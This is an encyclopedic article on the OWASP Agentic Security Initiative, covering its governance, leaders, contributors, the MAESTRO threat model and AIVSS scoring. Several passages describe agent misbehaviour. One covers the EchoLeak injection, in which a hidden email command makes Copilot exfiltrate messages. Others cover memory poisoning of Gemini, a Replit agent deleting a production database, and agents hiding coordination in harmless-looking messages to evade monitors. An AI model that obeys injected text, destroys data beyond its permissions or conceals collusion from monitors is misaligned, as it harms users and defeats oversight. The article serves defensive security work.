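# Leaders and contributors of the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative

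## The initiative and the offices that run it

The Agentic Security Initiative is a volunteer working group that writes free guidance on securing AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and acts through software tools with some autonomy. It is part of the GenAI Security Project, which is part of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Each of the three has its own officers, with similar titles.

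OWASP is an online community that produces free articles, methods, documentation and tools for securing software. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit established in the United States in 2004, supports the community's infrastructure and projects. Many people know OWASP through the OWASP Top 10, a ranked list of web application risks. OWASP (2025) presented the list's eighth edition in its annual impact report. An elected Global Board governs the foundation. The minutes of one board meeting, *March 2026 Videoconference* (OWASP, 2026), list seven members. None of them sits on the board of the GenAI Security Project, which is a separate body with its own rules.

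The GenAI Security Project is the part of OWASP that deals with generative AI. It began in May 2023 as the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). According to the project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Introduction and Background*, volunteers published a checklist for chief information security officers, a guide to deepfake incidents and a catalogue of security products in 2024.

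The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced the initiative in *Announcing the OWASP LLM and Gen AI Security Project Initiative*, dated 15 December 2024. The project argued that agents that plan, remember, call tools and talk to one another widen a risk already on the LLM list, "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it should have). The new group was to produce a threat model, a guide to mitigations, and a map of how its work related to existing taxonomies and products. It aimed to publish its first documents in February 2025, and *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* came out that month.

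The work has since spread across several subgroups. In June 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project's page *Agentic Security Initiative* listed separate Slack channels for a guide to securing agentic applications, a report on the state of the market, emerging research, cheat sheets, and FinBot, a mock financial application for practising attacks. The initiative launched an Agentic Research Council that same month to link academic work with practitioners' needs, Poireault (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe*.

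### From one list to an umbrella project

When the initiative started, its parent project was still named after a list, the LLM Top 10. The name changed in early 2025, and a mailing-list thread shows part of how that happened. On 25 February, Steve Springett, then vice chair of OWASP's Global Board, asked the Project Committee to review two AI projects for flagship status, which few OWASP projects hold (Springett, 2025, *Flagship status for two AI projects*). One of the two was the LLM Top 10, then graded "Lab", the middle of OWASP's three maturity levels.

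Starr Brown, the foundation's director of projects, answered that the LLM project's core team was about to rebrand it, with a year of double branding to keep its market recognition. Scott Clinton, co-chair of the project, attributed the change to earlier feedback from the committee. He wrote that the Top 10 would become one initiative alongside the others, which would protect the list's integrity as a separate deliverable. The two accounts are compatible, since Björn Kimminich, who replied with the committee's view, also welcomed the new name as something proposed before.

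Kimminich's main point was that the Global Board alone decides flagship status. He reported that the committee's endorsement is not needed, because strategic or political factors may be involved that the committee knows nothing about. Springett replied by quoting the committee's charter, under which the committee evaluates such requests and sends the board a recommendation. He said that if that no longer held, OWASP should amend the charter, and he would bring the motion to the board himself.

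The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced its new name and its promotion on 27 March 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM is now the GenAI Security Project* (2025). In the announcement, Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said that promotion is rare and requires a thorough evaluation and a vote of the Global Board. He did not say who had done the evaluation. Judging by the thread, the committee had concluded that its endorsement was unnecessary. The Agentic Security Initiative had been part of the LLM Top 10, but the renaming made both of them parts of the GenAI Security Project.

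The project's published figures for its size need careful reading. In the March 2025 release, it claimed over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries and nearly 8,000 active community members, but its own history gives the same figures for early 2024. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had passed 30,000 members, meaning members on LinkedIn. A far smaller group holds formal authority.

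### The offices and their rules

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance* sets out the rules. It adapts a "meritocratic" model by Ross Gardler and Gabriel Hanganu, in which people earn authority through sustained contribution. The current rules probably date from around March 2025, since Clinton and his colleagues discussed new governance structures at a project meeting on 26 March (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Ep.33 Meeting Mar 26 2025*, 2025). The table shows the four offices that matter for the initiative.

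| Office | What it decides | Who appoints | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project board | Vision, budgets, disputes, leadership appointments; final say on project matters | Simple majority of sitting board and core team members | Two years, staggered; a second clause has no fixed term, with one year desired | Two-thirds of the board |
| Core team (in full, the Core Project Management Team) | Day-to-day management; new initiatives, by vote with the board | The board, for operational and technical roles; initiative leads belong through their post | No fixed term; one year desired | Two-thirds of the board |
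| Initiative lead | Goals, roadmap and deliverables of one initiative | Core team and board, by approving the lead's proposal for a new initiative | None stated | Two-thirds of the core team, or of the board |
| Workstream lead | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

The two clauses on the board's term contradict each other. One provides for staggered two-year terms, for continuity. The other sets no term and includes, among the conditions of appointment, that a member should "successfully propose new initiative for the project". This second clause is identical to the core team's, and the condition makes little sense for a director, so the clause was most likely copied by mistake. That would make staggered two-year terms the real rule, but both clauses still stand, and a director disputing a departure date could cite either.

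The sitting board and the core team elect the board. The board appoints some of the core team, and the rest are initiative leads, whose posts depend on a vote of the board and core team. Anyone else can join any discussion and make proposals, but has no binding vote. The people in office therefore choose their own successors, directly or indirectly. This is a natural result of a model in which existing leaders judge who has earned a place, but it qualifies the phrase "decentralized, community-driven" in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter*.

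The board can also rewrite the rules alone at any time. When others propose changes, the core team must review them and the board must then ratify them. The core team's duties include approving changes to the governance model, but this is a weak check because the board can bypass it.

A prospective initiative lead submits a proposal of one or two pages, with goals, a roadmap, the people available to do the work, and a version that costs nothing. The core team reviews it, normally within four weeks, and the vote then stays open for 72 hours. Leads report every two weeks and may convene an Expert Review Board of outside specialists to advise on the initiative's output. The rules provide for appointing a lead when a new initiative is approved, but contain no procedure for choosing a successor for an existing one. If a lead steps down and no replacement appears, the board decides whether to retire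 the initiative. Presumably the board's general power to appoint or confirm leaders covers an ordinary handover.

The governance rules do not provide for workstream leads. The August 2026 version of the initiative's page, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agentic AI Security Initiative*, lists seven: Evgeniy Kokuykin, Allie Howe, Kayla Underkoffler, Keren Katz, Rock Lambros, Idan Habler and Helen Oakley. The column for their workstreams is blank. In practice these seven seem to matter a good deal. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from January 2026, shows them with the initiative's two co-leads as the "ASI Core Team". This team is internal to the initiative and separate from the core team defined in the governance rules, and its members do not gain a vote in the project by belonging to it.

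### Who holds the offices

On the leadership page, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Leadership & Contributors*, as stored in December 2026, the project board has five members:

- Scott Clinton, co-founder and co-chair of the project
- Ads Dawson, technical lead
- Sandy Dunn, co-lead of the AI governance initiative
- John Sotiropoulos, co-lead of the Agentic Security Initiative
- Steve Wilson, co-chair of the project and founder of the LLM Top 10

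All five directors also appear further down, in a list of fifteen initiative leads and core team members. If that list is complete, fifteen people elect the project board, and five of them sit on it. Eight votes would carry an electronic ballot. Any four directors together could remove the fifth, or anyone on the core team.

Ron F. Del Rosario, the initiative's other co-lead, belongs to the core team but not to the board. Sotiropoulos is therefore the only board member who co-leads the initiative, although Dunn's biography describes her as one of its core members.

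It is unclear whether the initiative still has two co-chairs, as the leadership page showed in December, but the evidence leans towards Clinton as sole chair. In March 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) still called him co-chair. The September 2026 release called him "chair and co-founder" and listed Wilson as founder of the LLM Top 10 and board member. Both titles changed at once, which looks more like a real change than loose wording. Wilson's entry on the leadership page also has an older version of his job title at his employer, the security company Exabeam, so the entry may simply be out of date. The governance rules do not settle the question because they do not define a chair.

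### Who counts as a lead

Several sources agree with the leadership page that Sotiropoulos and Del Rosario lead the initiative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a December post, lists both as "ASI Co-lead" in its byline. Poireault introduced Sotiropoulos as co-lead in June 2026. However, two other people have also been described as co-leads.

The first, Sonu Kumar, is listed with Del Rosario under "Initiative Leads" in a July 2026 copy of the initiative's page, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agentic Security Initiative*, which omits Sotiropoulos. This is weak evidence of a handover, because the page for the LLM list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI*, lists the same pair, while the leadership page lists Lambros and Wilson. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AIBOM Generator Initiative*, which concerns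 bills of materials for AI systems, lists Kumar with Jason Ross, but the leadership page lists its co-leads as Oakley and Dmitry Raidman. Kumar and Ross actually co-lead the project's red teaming initiative, which tests AI systems by attacking them.

The most likely explanation is that somebody filled in a website template once and then reused it. Other copied material supports this, since the page for the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* carries the agentic initiative's Slack channels, panel of experts and hackathon awards. The June copy of the agentic page had an "Initiative Leads" heading with no names under it, and the heading was gone by August. Sotiropoulos was identified as co-lead both before July and in December. The case that Kumar did not lead the agentic initiative is therefore very strong, though it rests on the pattern across these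 pages rather than on any correction by the project.

Kokuykin does hold a post in the initiative, whose page lists him as one of seven workstream leads. A 2026 conference biography, CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin*, has the heading "Co-Lead of the Agentic Security Initiative, OWASP", but its text describes him only as an active contributor. He is also not among the fifteen names on the leadership page, where an initiative lead would automatically belong. "Workstream lead" is therefore the better title for him. This conclusion is fairly firm, though a little less so than the one about Kumar, because the leadership page could have missed an appointment.

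People in the project use "lead" for almost any responsibility, so the inflated heading may not have been meant to mislead. Oakley's biography on the leadership page says she co-leads initiatives on AI bills of materials "and Agentic Security", but the title above it mentions only the bills of materials. Katz is co-lead of a document, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Another contributor signs a post on the project's website as co-lead of a single entry in that list, the one on memory and context poisoning. Of these roles, only initiative lead is an office under the rules, with a vote and a procedure for removal.

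## The people who lead the work

Scott Clinton and Steve Wilson have led the GenAI Security Project, John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario lead the initiative, and Keren Katz and others write and edit particular documents. Sotiropoulos also helps lead the project and writes and edits documents. Ken Huang, a prolific writer on AI security, contributed to the initiative's best-known list and leads a separate OWASP project on the same subject, but he holds no office in the initiative.

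### Running the project

Wilson, the founder of the LLM Top 10, came to Exabeam from Contrast Security and earlier worked at Citrix, Oracle and Sun Microsystems, according to OWASP's *Leadership & Contributors*. He also wrote *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, published by O'Reilly. Clinton leads the project's strategy, operations and growth, and he led the research for its survey of AI security products. He has spent more than 25 years as a technology executive, much of it building open-source businesses and industry consortiums.

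The two men give different but compatible reasons for going beyond a single list. In a 2025 podcast, SC Media's *Inside the OWASP GenAI Security Project*, Wilson said the project needed to serve more than just developers. A ranked list of flaws helps someone writing an application, but is less useful to a security chief deciding whether staff may use one.

In an April 2025 interview for IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'*, Clinton said the project had set up working groups because AI security raised a broad set of issues. People were asking about the threat from agents in particular. He wanted to know whether the data agents exchange is valid, whether they authenticate properly, and what happens when companies with little relevant experience connect them to older systems.

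To keep pace, Clinton publishes early and revises. The project already has experts on hand, so it can issue first impressions of a new risk and then improve them. He justified this by saying that boards want AI now and will not wait for their security staff to secure it. That is a good reason to publish early, but the early guidance may still be wrong.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project has been productive. SC Media's *How OWASP’s GenAI Security Project keeps up*, a 2025 podcast with Clinton, describes more than a year of new tools and reports "month after month", although the project sponsored both podcast segments. In September 2026 the project released a new edition of the LLM list and an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems.

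Fast revision can lead to inconsistencies. A month after the Agentic Top 10 came out, slides by Sotiropoulos were still labeled "Release Candidate", and the first risk was "Agent Goal Hijack" on one page and "Agent Behavior Hijack" on the next. Their explanation of cascading failures repeated the text for memory poisoning almost word for word. These mistakes were in a talk, not in the guidance.

### Running the initiative

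Sotiropoulos co-leads the initiative and chairs the Agentic Top 10. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) listed him as head of AI security at Kainos, an IT services company. By January 2026 he was describing himself as a practitioner at Deep Cyber, the firm he founded, so he seems to have moved around the turn of the year. He works on the security of AI programmes in government, healthcare and finance, and wrote *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, a book for practitioners.

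He also represented OWASP in the AI Safety Institute Consortium of NIST, the US standards agency, and belongs to the committee on securing AI at ETSI, a European standards body. He wrote the British government's implementation guide to its code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025.

His biographies differ on what became of that guide. OWASP describes it as "now the ETSI EN 304 223 standard", whereas Sotiropoulos called it "now part of" ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI. The second version is more believable, because an implementation guide explains how to meet requirements rather than setting them. A code of practice sets requirements, as a standard of this type does, so most likely the code became the standard and the guide supports it.

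Del Rosario heads AI security for the spend management and business network division of SAP, a large software company, and has worked on machine learning security since 2018. At SAP he developed internal frameworks for governing AI security and for tracking how well the company's AI systems are protected. He has a patent on using machine learning in secure software development. He is now researching prompting techniques that make a model reason in steps or check its own answers, and their uses in cyber defence.

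### The case for watching agents at runtime

Sotiropoulos's main public argument is that defenders must shift attention from how people build AI systems to what agents do once they are running. He made most of the technical case in his January 2026 slides, which NIST hosts, and stated the conclusion most plainly in a June interview with Poireault.

The usual way to govern software is to review the design, test the product and approve its release. This works best when the thing that runs is the thing somebody approved. An agent can depart from its approved state in several ways, and the Sotiropoulos slides give examples:

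- **It takes instructions from what it reads.** In a variant of an attack called EchoLeak, an attacker hides a command in an email. When the recipient later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker, using the recipient's own permissions.
- **It picks up components as it works.** Agents load outside tools and connect to other agents while running, so a reviewer cannot inspect the full supply chain beforehand.
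- **It remembers.** Developers increasingly adapt agents by changing what is in memory instead of retraining the model. Risks that used to belong to a controlled training process therefore turn up in live use. In one attack on Google's Gemini, planted text distorted the model's answers weeks later.

In June he added that attackers with AI agents need less time to turn a weakness into damage, so defenders need controls that work as fast as the agents do. He also drew on a paper he co-wrote, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which argues that agents working together can find new tools and combine them in ways no designer foresaw, so analysing each agent alone is inadequate. According to Poireault, he believes that incident response, attack testing and the tracing of responsibility must all change as a result.

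He recommends logging every action with its origin, watching for unexpected tool use or new communication partners, limiting how fast and how far an agent can act, and treating odd behaviour as a company would treat a suspected insider threat.

The argument is strong for memory and for groups of agents, where the dangerous configuration may not exist until after release. It is weaker for some of his other cases, such as the agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database. Better monitoring might have revealed the deletion sooner, but a design that withheld permission to delete the database would have prevented it. Monitoring at machine speed must also be largely automatic, so somebody has to design, test and govern the monitor.

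Sotiropoulos thinks companies have neglected runtime security, but he still supports secure design, so "shift" is a little too strong a word for his position. His slides put prevention ahead of detection, with narrow permissions, sandboxes and signed components. The multi-agent paper presents runtime oversight as a complement to secure design, and the British guide he wrote covers the whole life of a system.

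### Writing the documents

Katz, co-lead of the Agentic Top 10, manages AI security groups at Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses. She came there from Apex Security, which Tenable acquired. When the list came out, OWASP quoted her as saying that companies were already exposed to attacks on agents, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". She thought the published information was overwhelming and argued that defenders need both good security instincts and an understanding of how agents work.

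In the launch post, she, Sotiropoulos and Del Rosario wrote that the ten entries respond to real incidents and "are not theoretical risks". They gave a named case for six entries, including EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, but none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, or the exploitation of human trust. Sotiropoulos's slides a month later illustrated these four with invented scenarios. The four may well be serious, but the post gives less evidence that they have already happened.

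Helen Oakley, a vice-president for software and AI security at SAP, created the FinBot practice application. She also co-created a tool that generates a bill of materials (a list of components) for AI models. Rock Lambros, a former chief information security officer, is director of AI standards and governance at the agent security company Zenity. He also runs his own consultancy, RockCyber, and writes a newsletter for executives.

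### Ken Huang and MAESTRO

Huang runs DistributedApps.ai, a training and consulting firm, and has written or co-written several books on AI and blockchain, including *Generative AI Security* (2024). Much of his influence comes through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body where he co-chairs the working groups on AI safety. He was a core contributor to the LLM Top 10, and in OWASP's *Industry Recognition*, a page of endorsements, he says he was honoured to contribute to the Agentic Top 10. But the leadership page does not list him among the project's directors, leads or core team, and Sotiropoulos's slides do not include him in the initiative's core team.

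His best-known idea in this field is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method of threat modelling, which is the systematic search for ways an attacker could harm a system. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) began by comparing six older methods. The most familiar is STRIDE, a set of six threat categories from Microsoft that includes spoofing and tampering. He argued that these methods work poorly for systems that act unpredictably, learn from data an attacker can poison, and interact with other agents.

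MAESTRO divides an agentic system into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats in each.

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | Inputs crafted to make the model err |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, stored documents and retrieval | Poisoned data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library |
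| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud services and local servers | A compromised software container |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | False monitoring data that conceals an attack |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | An attacker takes over a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | A malicious agent posing as a legitimate one |

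The method has six steps. The analyst breaks the system down by layer, finds the threats within each layer, and looks for attacks that cross layers. The analyst then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and puts them in place with continued monitoring.

The layers are most useful in the third step. In Huang's example, an attacker enters through a weakness in a container (layer 4), reaches a running agent, and plants false data in its store (layer 2). The next model update is trained on that data, which damages the foundation model (layer 1). Three teams that each check only their own layer could easily miss the attack path as a whole.

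MAESTRO is a sensible checklist of places to look for threats, but Huang's article does not show that it works better than older methods. Huang points to gaps in those methods and reports no trial in which analysts using MAESTRO found more threats than analysts using STRIDE. He also acknowledges that adding AI threats to an existing method could fill several of the gaps.

People in the initiative have worked with Huang on MAESTRO. In April 2025, he and Idan Habler, one of the initiative's workstream leads, applied it to Google's protocol for communication between agents.

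### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

Huang also leads the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an OWASP project separate from the initiative. It gives flaws in agentic systems a numerical severity score. His co-leaders are Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. He leads another OWASP list, the Agentic Skills Top 10, according to OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool*.

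Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. Huang explained in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that AIVSS adds measures for AI-specific factors, such as autonomy and goal manipulation. The idea is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can act without approval.

In version 0.8, OWASP sets out ten amplifying factors, among them autonomy, access to tools, persistent memory and the ability to modify itself. The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. Two formulas follow:

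Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.5, 0.97 or 1, depending on how mature the known attacks are. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. With the default multiplier of 0.97, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6 in an agent whose factors add up to 7 gets an uplift of 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7, and a final score of 8.7. Strong defences would bring it down to 5.8.

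This formula fixed a fault in the 2025 draft, version 0.5, which made a critical flaw look moderate if it was in a mildly agentic system. In that draft, OWASP gave a hypothetical supply-chain flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, an agentic score of 2 and a final score of 5.5. The final score is consistent with averaging the other two and taking off 3%. Under the new formula, an agent's features can raise the score but not lower it.

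Some weaknesses remain. If all ten factors are at their maximum and attacks are mature, every undefended flaw scores 10, whether it started at 2 or 9. The values 0, 0.5 and 1 are also ranks rather than measurements, so adding them is a convention, and the document includes a caveat about this.

AIVSS has its own list of ten core risks, with tool misuse first. Project contributors surveyed in December 2025 put access control violations first instead. They ranked manipulation of an agent's goals, tenth on the list, near the top, and cascading failures, third on the list, near the bottom. The document calls the survey an "external validation signal", which overstates its independence, since the respondents were the project's own contributors. The averages were close together, so the order in either ranking should not carry much weight.

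The membership of the two projects overlaps considerably. Del Rosario and Habler were founding members of AIVSS, Katz reviewed its 2025 draft, and Bargury sits on the initiative's Expert Review Board.

### The Precize list and the Agentic Top 10

Vishwas Manral of the security company Precize began a list of agentic risks that predates both projects' lists. Its public repository dates from 15 November 2024, a month before OWASP announced the initiative, and had the description "Working to create the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI". The list, Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (2024), credits Huang in its introduction with editing the text and converting it to OWASP's format. It also lists Wilson as an author, for aligning it with the work on LLMs, and another contributor as "OWASP organization ambassador".

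The involvement of people with standing in OWASP and the group's hope for an OWASP title do not make this an OWASP document. The same introduction places the project under a different body, the AI & Cloud Governance Council. In a later, undated foreword, Precize called the effort independent and entirely voluntary, with more than 50 participants from 20 organisations and no money from vendors, though its contact address still contained "owasp".

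The Precize list was very probably a source for AIVSS. Five of its ten risk names reappear unchanged in the 2025 draft of the scoring system, including "Agent Untraceability" and "Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation". A sixth differs only by the added word "Insecure". Manral, Huang and Akram Sheriff, the three editors of the Precize list, were founding members of AIVSS. However, the draft cites the initiative's own *Threats and Mitigations* as the source of its risks and matches them against the fifteen threats in that document.

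The claim that the Agentic Top 10 came from AIVSS is disputed, or at least made by only one side. Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS describes the Top 10 as "derived from" its risk categories and "largely based" on them. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues mentions AIVSS only as one of several efforts the list maps to. Sotiropoulos described the Top 10 as built on the initiative's existing work.

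The names of the risks give each side some support. "Unexpected Code Execution", "Rogue Agents" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" in the Agentic Top 10 closely follow entries in *Threats and Mitigations*, and AIVSS has no separate category for the first two. But supply-chain risk was on both the Precize and AIVSS lists and was not a separate threat in the initiative's first document. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the LLM Top 10 also had a supply-chain entry. AIVSS may have influenced the Agentic Top 10, but the names are not enough to show that the Agentic Top 10 was derived from it.

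Neither AIVSS's account of the Top 10's origins nor the initiative's launch post mentions the Precize list as a source. It is plausible that the list influenced the Top 10 indirectly, through AIVSS or Huang's own contribution, but it is unproven that the Top 10 derives directly from it. Manral's earlier start is not enough to prove this, since anyone listing the dangers of agents in 2024 would have arrived at several of the same ones.

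## Who the contributors are and who employs them

Most people who work on the initiative's documents hold no office in it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls them contributors, which its rules define as community members who help the project "in concrete and substantial ways". Nobody selects them, and the rules require no particular skill or commitment. They do not have to join OWASP or sign an agreement, according to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*. Contributors who add text to a document give the project the right to publish that text under an open licence. Newcomers can contact an initiative lead to volunteer, or "lurk and learn for a while".

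The same rules define "expert" more narrowly, as someone with specialised knowledge of a relevant field and a record of continued, significant contribution. The project uses "expert" and "contributor" almost interchangeably in its publicity, as in its claim of 600 "contributing experts". Probably nobody checked all 600 people against the definition, since the rules contain no procedure for doing so.

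### How many there are

The project's 30,000 LinkedIn members, up from 25,000 in March 2026, follow its work rather than contribute to it. The figure of 600 is closer to the number of contributors, but it covers the whole GenAI Security Project and more than 130 companies, not just the Agentic Security Initiative.

The project published two different figures for the number of contributors to the Agentic Top 10 at its launch. OWASP's press release claimed input from "over 100" parties, counting individual researchers together with "user organizations" and technology providers. On the list's download page, OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 individual experts, researchers and practitioners. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of "hundreds of contributors" and thousands of comments.

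These claims can all be true, since "over 100" is only a minimum. The higher figure probably includes people who commented on the draft. In his January 2026 slides, Sotiropoulos described a large public consultation whose participants included the bank ABN AMRO, Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's financial regulator. People who only commented are contributors in a loose sense, but they did not write entries. "Over 100" is the safer figure for people who had some input, and neither figure estimates how many wrote the text.

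The smallest count of contributors includes only those named in finished documents. The project's pages differ slightly on who should be named. Under the governance rules, contributors and reviewers will be listed in the work they helped with, but the guide for new contributors limits this to "significant" contributors and does not define the word. Presumably the initiative leads decide who qualifies.

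### The names in *Threats and Mitigations*

Version 1.1 of the initiative's first document, OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), lists 39 contributors and seven reviewers. The contributors are the two co-leads, 12 people marked "core" and 25 others. The document names an employer for 32 of the contributors, and 24 different employers in total.

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
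|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 13 | SAP (4), Intuit (3), IBM (2), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Aspen Technology, Meta, Twilio |
| Security vendors | 8 | Zenity (2), Apex Security, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Pangea, Trend Micro, Vijil |
| Consultancies and IT services | 7 | Cloudsec.ai (2), Cyber Growth, DistributedApps.ai, Kainos, Raft, RockCyber |
| Banks and other users | 4 | Bank of Montreal, Commerzbank, Hilton, Lyft |
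| None stated | 7 | |

Sorting the employers into groups involves some judgment. Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, could count as a user of agents, and moving its three contributors to the last group would nearly double that group. Even then, technology companies would supply the most people, security vendors would supply about a fifth, and organisations that mainly buy and use AI would supply few.

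Security vendors also employ three of the 14 co-leads and core contributors, or about a fifth. SAP alone employs three as well. If any employer stands out in this document, it is SAP, which sells business software and has to secure its own AI.

SAP, IBM and AWS also have a commercial interest, since they sell agents or the tools to build them. That gives them some reason to prefer guidance that makes agents look manageable, while firms that sell protection against agents have some reason to prefer guidance that makes them look hard to manage. A mixed list of authors is therefore useful. The shortage of users on it matters more than the number of vendors, because users have to pay for whatever the guidance recommends. Several large users commented on the Agentic Top 10 during its consultation, but none is known to have been an author.

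### What the names leave out

Some of the employers in the contributor list are out of date. Version 1.1, which OWASP published in December 2025, lists Keren Katz at Apex Security and the reviewer Hyrum Anderson at Robust Intelligence, but OWASP's press release that month lists them at Tenable and Cisco. Version 1.1 also gives Steve Wilson and Scott Clinton titles from before the parent project changed its name. OWASP most likely carried much of the list over from the February edition.

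The document omits other affiliations. It lists Evgeniy Kokuykin under Raft, but CyberRisk Alliance describes him as chief executive of HiveTrace, which builds guardrails and attack-testing tools for AI systems. It lists Rock Lambros under his own consultancy, but he now also works for Zenity. Counting both men as vendor staff would raise the number of vendor staff from eight to ten, although Lambros may have joined Zenity after the document came out.

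Contributors listed without an employer are not necessarily independent. Emmanuel Guilherme has no employer on the list, but according to OWASP's *Core Team Member* he is a senior IT auditor at an unnamed multinational company. The list also gives no employer for Sandy Dunn, who sits on the project board.

The document's most important omission is how much each person wrote. One of the 25 ordinary contributors may have drafted a whole chapter while another corrected a paragraph. The "core" label helps a little, but it does not match the initiative's current core team. Katz, Lambros and Allie Howe are on that team but appear in the document without the label, and eight of the 12 people with the label are not on the team. The label probably marks the main contributors to this one document.

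The project could easily provide better information about who wrote what, because contributors work in Google Docs and on GitHub, which both record edits. Even naming each section's main author would help. Until then, a count of contributors' employers shows which organizations had access to the drafting, but it is weak evidence of which ones shaped the result.

### Academics and the Agentic Research Council

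None of the 39 contributors is listed with a university, although the project's charter promises contributions from "industries, academia, and government sectors". One contributor, Kokuykin, also leads AI security research at ITMO University in Russia. The reviewers include one person each from two public research bodies, NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Three universities are among the project's supporters.

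The Agentic Research Council aims to bring academics into the initiative. John Sotiropoulos told Poireault in June 2026 that the initiative had so far concentrated on practitioners, meaning security chiefs and developers. He said researchers and practitioners already exchanged ideas "in an ad hoc fashion", and he wanted something more coordinated. The council was meant to keep a public list of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor doctoral work. Its results were meant to feed into guidance, tools and standards faster than standards bodies usually manage.

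In June most of this was still a plan. Sotiropoulos said the members would first agree how to work and adopt "transparent charters", and the council would then get its own page on the project's website. In November the site's main menu, as shown on the page for OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), did not list the council. This is only a slight sign of slow progress, because the council may have a page elsewhere.

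The council's first topic was the security of systems in which many agents interact. Poireault attributed a paper on this subject to the initiative, but the list of authors does not support that. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) has 24 authors, half of whom have a university affiliation. The project lead is Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford. Ron F. Del Rosario, Katz and Sotiropoulos list the initiative as an affiliation, but none of the three is among the seven people credited with major contributions or an advisory role.

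The paper also dates from May 2025, a year before the council. Its current text cites work from 2026, so the April date in Poireault's article is probably the date of a revision. The paper is best described as an Oxford-led academic paper with three co-authors from the initiative.

Academics could add work like that of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who deliberately look for threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. The group describes Ken Huang's MAESTRO, by contrast, as a practical catalogue of known threats.

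The paper claims that agents may be able to hide their coordination inside messages that look harmless, so an observer who can read all the traffic could still miss it. If so, the logging and monitoring that the initiative recommends can achieve only a limited amount, however good the product. Several contributors work for companies that sell monitoring, and a group made up mostly of industry staff might be slow to dwell on this limit. However, three people from the initiative co-wrote the paper, so the initiative's leaders are plainly willing to hear the argument.

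### Sponsors and supporters

A sponsor gives the project money. The first 11 sponsors, which OWASP (2024) announced with the 2025 edition of the LLM list, included Palo Alto Networks, Pangea, Lakera and Snyk. The price list from OWASP has two levels:

| Company | Gold, per year | Silver, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
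| Startup with under $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, a company that sponsors the project gets its logo on the website and in every document or tool the project produces. It also gets joint webinars, discounts on event sponsorship and access to the project's media partners. The money pays for operations, outreach and education, and for some initiatives and research. OWASP says the project needs sponsors because the foundation can give it only limited resources.

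Supporters lend staff time, expertise or other resources. Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* lists 108 supporters, one apparently twice. They range from Google and Microsoft to small consultancies, and include Precize, the company behind the earlier list of agentic risks. Of the 39 contributors, 15 worked for a company on the supporters' list. This overlap is expected because lending staff is one way to become a supporter.

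### What "vendor-neutral" covers

The OWASP Foundation lists being "vendor neutral" among its core values. The GenAI Security Project promises in *Threats and Mitigations* that sponsors "do not receive special governance considerations". The project repeats this promise on its sponsorship page and adds that it designed the programme to protect its neutrality.

Under the written rules, sponsors have no vote, because only individuals can hold voting offices. Money could still affect which work gets done, but anyone proposing an initiative must include a version that costs nothing, which limits a sponsor's leverage.

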